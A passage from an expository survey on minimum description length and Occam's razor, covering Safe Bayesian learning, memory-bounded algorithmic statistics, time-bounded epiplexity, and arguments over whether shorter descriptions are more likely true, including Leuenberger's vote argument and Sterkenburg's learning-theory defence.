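Grünwald and van Ommen proposed another repair, which raises every likelihood to a power η below 1 and so multiplies the data part of the description by η. With η = 0.9, the good rule's total falls to about 65,000 bits, while the best of the bad rules stays near 70,000. Their "Safe Bayesian" algorithm learns η from the data, which standard MDL and Bayesian methods cannot do. As of 2019, Grünwald and Roos expected the same change to work for MDL in general.

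Adding every mixture of the models to the class would also restore convergence. But the method would then converge to the mixture closest to the truth in code length, which may classify new cases worse than the best single rule.

### Limits on memory

One alternative to choosing codes by hand is to use shortest programs but limit their memory. *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (Milovanov, 2018) defines a string's complexity as the length of the shortest program that accepts that string, rejects every other string and never uses more than m bits of memory. Such a program has finitely many possible states, so one can tell whether it is stuck in a loop. This avoids the halting problem and makes the complexity computable in principle, though computing it may take exponential time.

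There are then no non-stochastic strings either. If x has complexity k, the set of all strings with complexity at most k is a simple model of x with almost no deficiency, because it has about 2^k members and a program given only k and m can recognise them by checking every program of up to k bits. Without the memory limit, the same set takes about k bits to specify, because nobody can tell when the list of its members is complete.

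Milovanov restricts the models to a chosen family, because a model that fits every string doesn't explain any particular one. For example, each model might contain all the strings that begin with a given sequence of bits. A string of 1,000 irregular bits followed by 1,000 zeros has no good simple model in this family, because its regularity is at the end.

For suitable families of models, Milovanov proves a version of the earlier theorem on removing superfluous information. If a model contains k bits of information unrelated to x, the family contains another model of x that is about k bits simpler and at most twice as large. Searching for this model as in the original proof would take too much memory, so he searches among the outputs of a pseudorandom generator instead. He leaves open whether small randomness deficiency always leads to a model with small optimality deficiency when memory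 is limited, as it does without the limit.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a two-part description with a time limit. Their models are programs that can both draw a sample and compute the probability of any given string within T steps. Among these, let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + average of −log P(X),

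where X stands for the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The average code length under P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is what looks like noise to that observer. Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a simple alternating sequence has little of either.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom data. Suppose a cryptographic generator turns a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, so the output contains only 256 bits of information for her. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer, the output's entropy is almost the full million bits and its epiplexity is almost constant. The test at the start of this section helps explain why. A fast model that reliably saved many bits on the generator's output would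 almost never save them on real coin tosses, so the saving would distinguish the two. By definition, no fast program can distinguish a secure generator's output from coin tosses.

Their experiment with cellular automata separates structure from noise. A row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes 48 times under a fixed rule that computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy. Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish the three cases, because in each one a very short program computes the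 last row from the first.

The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games. Given enough computing time, both entropy and epiplexity were higher when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them. Without a limit on computing time, the total information would be the same in either order, up to small terms.

One way to estimate epiplexity is to record the code length a network gives each item before training on it, and add up the excess over the code lengths the fully trained network would give. The coin predictor that adds a half to each count is a small example. It used 91.8 bits to encode 70 heads in 100 tosses, while its final estimate of the bias would have needed 88.1. The difference of 3.65 bits is nearly the NML penalty, and represents what the predictor had to learn about the coin.

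For neural networks this estimate is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to transmit those samples. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank data sets similarly.

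The theory guarantees little structure. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a million bits, this lower bound is about 20 bits times an unknown constant. The definition also averages over the distribution of X, which is unavailable when the measure is unknown. In practice, Finzi and colleagues replace the average with results on data held back from training, so the method suits large collections of similar items better than a single strange outcome.

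Later work stresses how much depends on the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that simulated market crises can teach a model a great deal, but that their measured structure can drop sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes instead to measure how much a learner's internal state reveals about the hidden structure of its environment. It uses the time-limited description length when that structure is not available for comparison.

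Time limits leave open whether to keep searching for a shorter description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) address this question in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They follow the length of the shortest program that prints the data within r steps as r increases. They prove that if the data come from certain broad priors over strings, the expected further shortening falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement. Their experiments with three simple universal computing systems were consistent with this result. A statistician whose compressor has found no shorter description for a long time therefore has some reason to stop, but the result is an average over many strings, and her data may still contain a pattern that takes much longer to find.

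## Whether a shorter description is more likely to be true

A statistician who prefers the model with the shortest description may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that a simple model is, by definition, one with a short description. A stronger claim is that people who choose short descriptions predict well. The strongest is that a model with a short description is more likely to be true than one with a longer description. All three are called Occam's razor, and writers often support one with an argument for another.

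The definition requires an agreed language for the descriptions but no evidence. Theorems support the claim about prediction, chiefly the result that the universal mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the source is computable. No such theorem supports the claim about truth. The prior 2^−K(p) favours models with short programs, but a prior is an assumption in Bayes's rule. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who made the assumption openly in 1997 when he wrote that the simplest hypothesis is "more likely to be the true one" and called this an ultimate a priori principle. The paper objects that he leaves "simplicity" imprecise.

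### Why short models might do better

Vitányi and Li claim in their textbook that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for Solomonoff-style prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, reconstructs the argument for this. Solomonoff's mixture gives more probability to outcomes that make the whole record easier to compress. By the convergence theorem, it also predicts reliably in almost every case, meaning for every source that a computer with random bits can imitate. A preference for compressible data therefore seems to make a predictor reliable, but the argument already depends on a premise about the source.

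Another argument relies on counting and doesn't require a computable source. Suppose the models are rules that label cases 0 or 1, and the statistician wants a rule that is wrong less than 10% of the time. A bad rule, one that is wrong at least 10% of the time, labels 200 independent cases all correctly with a probability of at most 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. Fewer than 2^20 rules, about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so the probability that any bad rule among them fits all 200 cases is less than 1 in 1,300. If she allows descriptions of up to 300 bits, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

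Shortness matters here only because few rules can be short. A million very long rules would have the same guarantee, provided she listed them before seeing the data. Sterkenburg (2026) likewise notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that a class with only a few very complicated hypotheses still counts as simple in learning theory.

*It's all in your head* (2026) distinguishes two Bayesian versions of Occam's razor. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys explicitly gave simpler models higher priors. Later writers described a version that works automatically, even if the priors are equal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, which leaves less for the one that occurred.

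The earlier comparison of a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias is an example. Fifty heads in 100 tosses favour the fair coin by 8 to 1, because the other model spreads its probability over every bias.

This automatic razor penalises flexibility, which is different from description length. A coin with a 51.73% chance of heads takes longer to describe than a fair coin, but it is just as inflexible. With equal priors, Bayes's rule does not penalise the biased coin for its longer description. Anyone who wants to favour the fair coin for its shorter description has to give it a higher prior, as Wrinch and Jeffreys did for simpler laws.

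### A vote among long programs

Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*, tries to prove the razor without favouring simple models at the start. He considers all self-delimiting programs of exactly n bits, where n is very large, and keeps those that print the observations so far followed by some prediction. Each program has one vote. He proves that the number of n-bit programs that print x is

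2^(n − K(x) − K(n)),

up to a constant factor. Suppose the shortest program for the record followed by outcome a has 100 bits, and the shortest for the record followed by b has 130. Then a gets about 2^30, or a billion, times as many votes as b. The long programs elect the same prediction as the shortest one.

We can show that x gets at least this many votes by combining the shortest program for x, the shortest program for n, and a fixed instruction to read n bits in total and ignore the ones left over. Each way of filling the leftover bits gives another program that prints x. The proof that x doesn't get many more votes uses the Kraft inequality and a rule for adding complexities. It also requires that n contain no information about the predictions, since a carefully chosen length could otherwise favour one of them.

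Leuenberger lists five premises:

- Scientific models are reproducible, so anyone can follow them as instructions.
- A Turing machine can carry out any such instructions (the Church–Turing thesis).
- Every program counts as a possible model.
- By common sense, the untyped lambda calculus is extremely simple. This is a minimal programming language whose only operation is substitution.
- Science should be impartial.

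The argument depends mainly on the last premise. Copies of the shortest program, padded with bits that the computer ignores, make up at least a fixed fraction of the votes. If all the programs that print the same thing shared one vote, a and b would tie. The argument therefore favours short descriptions because it is impartial among programs rather than among predictions. Leuenberger himself rejects an older argument, based on the coding theorem, because it counts random bits that come after the end of a program and never affect its output. His own proof puts such bits inside the program. To turn shares of the vote into probabilities, he also has to assume that each of these long programs is equally likely to be right.

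The constant factor is another weakness. Leuenberger expects the constants to be in the hundreds of bits, which could easily reverse a 30-bit advantage. He argues that the unknown deviations should have the same probability distribution for both predictions, so they cancel on average. But he also considers a case in which each deviation is equally likely to be plus or minus 100 bits, which gives a 25% chance that b gets 2^170 times as many votes as a. He replies that b need not be probable even then, because other predictions are possible. But those other predictions don't change the comparison between a and b, and a 25% chance that b gets more votes is hard to reconcile with odds of a billion to one against it.

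Leuenberger also concedes that the laws of physics may well be complicated. This is consistent with his theorem, as a small example shows. Suppose a prior divides a total probability of 1/(k(k + 1)) equally among the 2^k models of k bits. Any 10-bit model is then about 3,900 times as probable as any 20-bit model. Yet the true model has more than k bits with probability 1/(k + 1), which falls so slowly that the average complexity is infinite. Both can hold because there are many more complicated models than simple ones. So even if the proof succeeds, it supports choosing the simpler of two given models but doesn't imply that the truth is simple.

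### What the convergence theorem assumes

Leuenberger agrees with Sterkenburg that the argument from convergence fails. Sterkenburg shows this by restating the argument in Bayesian terms. Solomonoff defined his predictor using programs and coin tosses, but it is also a mixture of all "effective" sources, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A Bayesian who predicts with this mixture assumes that the source is effective. By the convergence theorem, her predictions are reliable if the source is effective. So the argument shows only that a predictor that assumes an effective source does well when that assumption is true.

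A mixture learns any computable source to which it gives positive weight, so convergence doesn't depend on giving simple sources more weight. The weights affect only how quickly it learns. If a 10-bit source has weight 2^−10 and a 100-bit source has weight 2^−100, the upper bounds on the expected total squared error are 6.9 and 69. Swapping the weights swaps the bounds. Favouring short descriptions therefore helps if the sources people meet tend to have short descriptions, which is an empirical question.

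Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that the same predictor has many equivalent definitions. For example, one can feed a suitable machine tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one. The predictions stay the same, but a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone. Dominance guarantees that the predictions are reliable under every definition, and Sterkenburg sees no further role for Occam's razor.

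He also points out that every computable predictor favours simplicity in some language. For example, suppose a predictor always gives a 90% chance that the next toss will differ from the last. Its code uses 16 bits for a hundred alternating tosses and 330 bits for a hundred zeros, so the zeros are the more complicated sequence in that language. The advice to prefer simplicity therefore doesn't rule out any computable predictor until someone specifies the language.

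One could defend the original argument by saying that every valid proof draws out what its premises contain. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Sandy Zabell making this point, and accepts that a proof can still be valuable if it connects two ideas that seemed unrelated. For this proof to do so, compressibility would have to be a natural kind of simplicity, not just another name for the assumption that the source is effective. Sterkenburg says his criticism has no direct consequences for practical MDL, which measures the complexity of classes of models and in which computability has no special role.

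### Two languages that disagree

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 50 times and got a 1 every time. Consider two models, one in which every toss gives 1 and another in which the first 100 tosses give 1 and all later tosses give 0. Both fit the 50 tosses perfectly, so the data part of each description is empty.

Language A has a 2-bit command that prints ones forever. Another 2-bit command prints ones up to a stated toss and zeros after it, and stating the number 100 takes about 13 more bits. Language B has the same commands, but its computer swaps ones and zeros after the hundredth digit.

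| Model | Length in language A (bits) | Length in language B (bits) | Toss 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| 1 for the first 100 tosses, then 0 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who uses 2^−length as a prior gives odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favor of the first model when using language A, and the same odds in favor of the second model when using language B. If the next 50 tosses all give 1, the two users come no closer to agreeing, because both models predict those results with certainty. The users then make opposite predictions for toss 101, and each is almost sure of their own.

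The invariance theorem limits this disagreement to a constant, which is a good reply when evidence accumulates. If the true source is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the alternative is a fair coin, about 450 tosses outweigh a 13-bit handicap against the true source. But the reply requires people to choose their languages before they collect the data. Sterkenburg notes that once the data are fixed, someone can make the difference as large as they like by choosing a suitable language. In the example, they only have to move the reversal past the end of the record.

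In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) finds a further problem with relying on large amounts of data. Supporters of Solomonoff's method say that predictions based on different languages eventually converge, and that although the method is uncomputable, people can use computable approximations to it. Neth points out that these approximations do not always converge, so supporters can't use both replies together.

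Another reply is that language B is contrived. Leuenberger argues that common sense can recognise a simple language without a formal measure of complexity, and that a language with elaborate built-in routines can hide the complexity of a model. This is a sensible reason to reject language B, but a formal test for naturalness is harder to find. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines as those that other machines imitate most often when they run random programs. According to Leuenberger, Müller proved that this approach cannot work.

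Even if everyone agreed on a natural language, that would settle only the definition of simplicity. Sterkenburg argues that we would then need a new theorem showing that predictors based on this language are more reliable than predictors based on other languages. The convergence theorem can't show this, because it applies equally to language B.

### Every prior favours some ordering

If infinitely many models exclude one another, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most a thousand of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Likewise, only finitely many can reach any given positive probability. If only finitely many models have each degree of complexity, then any given simple model with a positive probability is more probable than every sufficiently complex model. This can look like a proof that simple models are more probable, and the online essay *A Proof of Occam's Razor*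 presents an argument of this kind.

A reader objected in the comments that the argument works equally well for a made-up property, "flubbity", as long as only finitely many models have each degree of it. The reader defined flubbity as a million minus the complexity for models with complexity below a million, and as the complexity for the rest. A prior that favours low flubbity then gives higher probability to the more complex of any two models with complexity below a million, and probably every model anyone will ever use is below that limit.

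So every prior over infinitely many models must eventually favour the early members of any list, whether the list is ordered by length or anything else. This preference may begin arbitrarily far down the list. The result depends on the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate models add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without this rule, each model could have probability zero.

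### Simplicity as a policy for learning

Sterkenburg's 2026 paper on learning theory defends a preference for simplicity as a means to an end. A learner sees m independent cases from an unknown source and picks a rule from a class she has chosen. She wants each rule's error rate on these cases to be close to its error rate on new ones, so that she can tell how good the rule she picked is.

Whether she gets this depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. If the VC dimension is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two error rates differ, for every rule in the class at once, by at most a constant times

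√[(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / m].

If it is infinite, no such guarantee holds for all sources. The learner therefore has a reason to keep the class simple even if she believes the truth is complicated. If the class contains no good rule, she will probably see that from the errors on her sample.

A family of functions can have a short description and still have an infinite VC dimension. The waves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but they can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

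A learner who doesn't want to commit herself to one class can use a series of them, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. She gives each class a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and minimises the error rate on the sample plus a constant times

√[(VC dimension + log(1/w) + log(1/δ)) / m].

This trade-off between fit and simplicity comes with a guarantee. The term log(1/w) is the length of a codeword for the class, so it again depends on the choice of ordering. The guarantee holds even if she gives the largest weight to polynomials of degree 50. But the VC dimension doesn't depend on how she describes the class. The theory therefore justifies part of the razor independently of language, though only for classes of rules and independent cases. She still needs to know enough about the subject to choose classes that contain good rules.

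*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Sterkenburg's argument and replies that "simplicity" is too vague to guide decisions in general. This objection applies more to everyday uses of the word than to the VC dimension, which has an exact definition.

Neural networks have revived the older idea that individual models can be simple. Many networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well, which classical learning theory cannot explain. According to several newer explanations, the networks that predict well are the simple ones among all those that fit. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good predictions. In their view, calling these networks "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like an established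 principle.

Some of the evidence for these explanations is experimental. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a network's parameters are chosen at random, the probability that it computes a given function falls roughly as 2^−L, where L measures the function's complexity using an ordinary compression method. This preference for simple functions could help explain why networks predict well, if real data have the same kind of regularity. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but only a starting point, because researchers still need to determine which kinds of data suit this preference.
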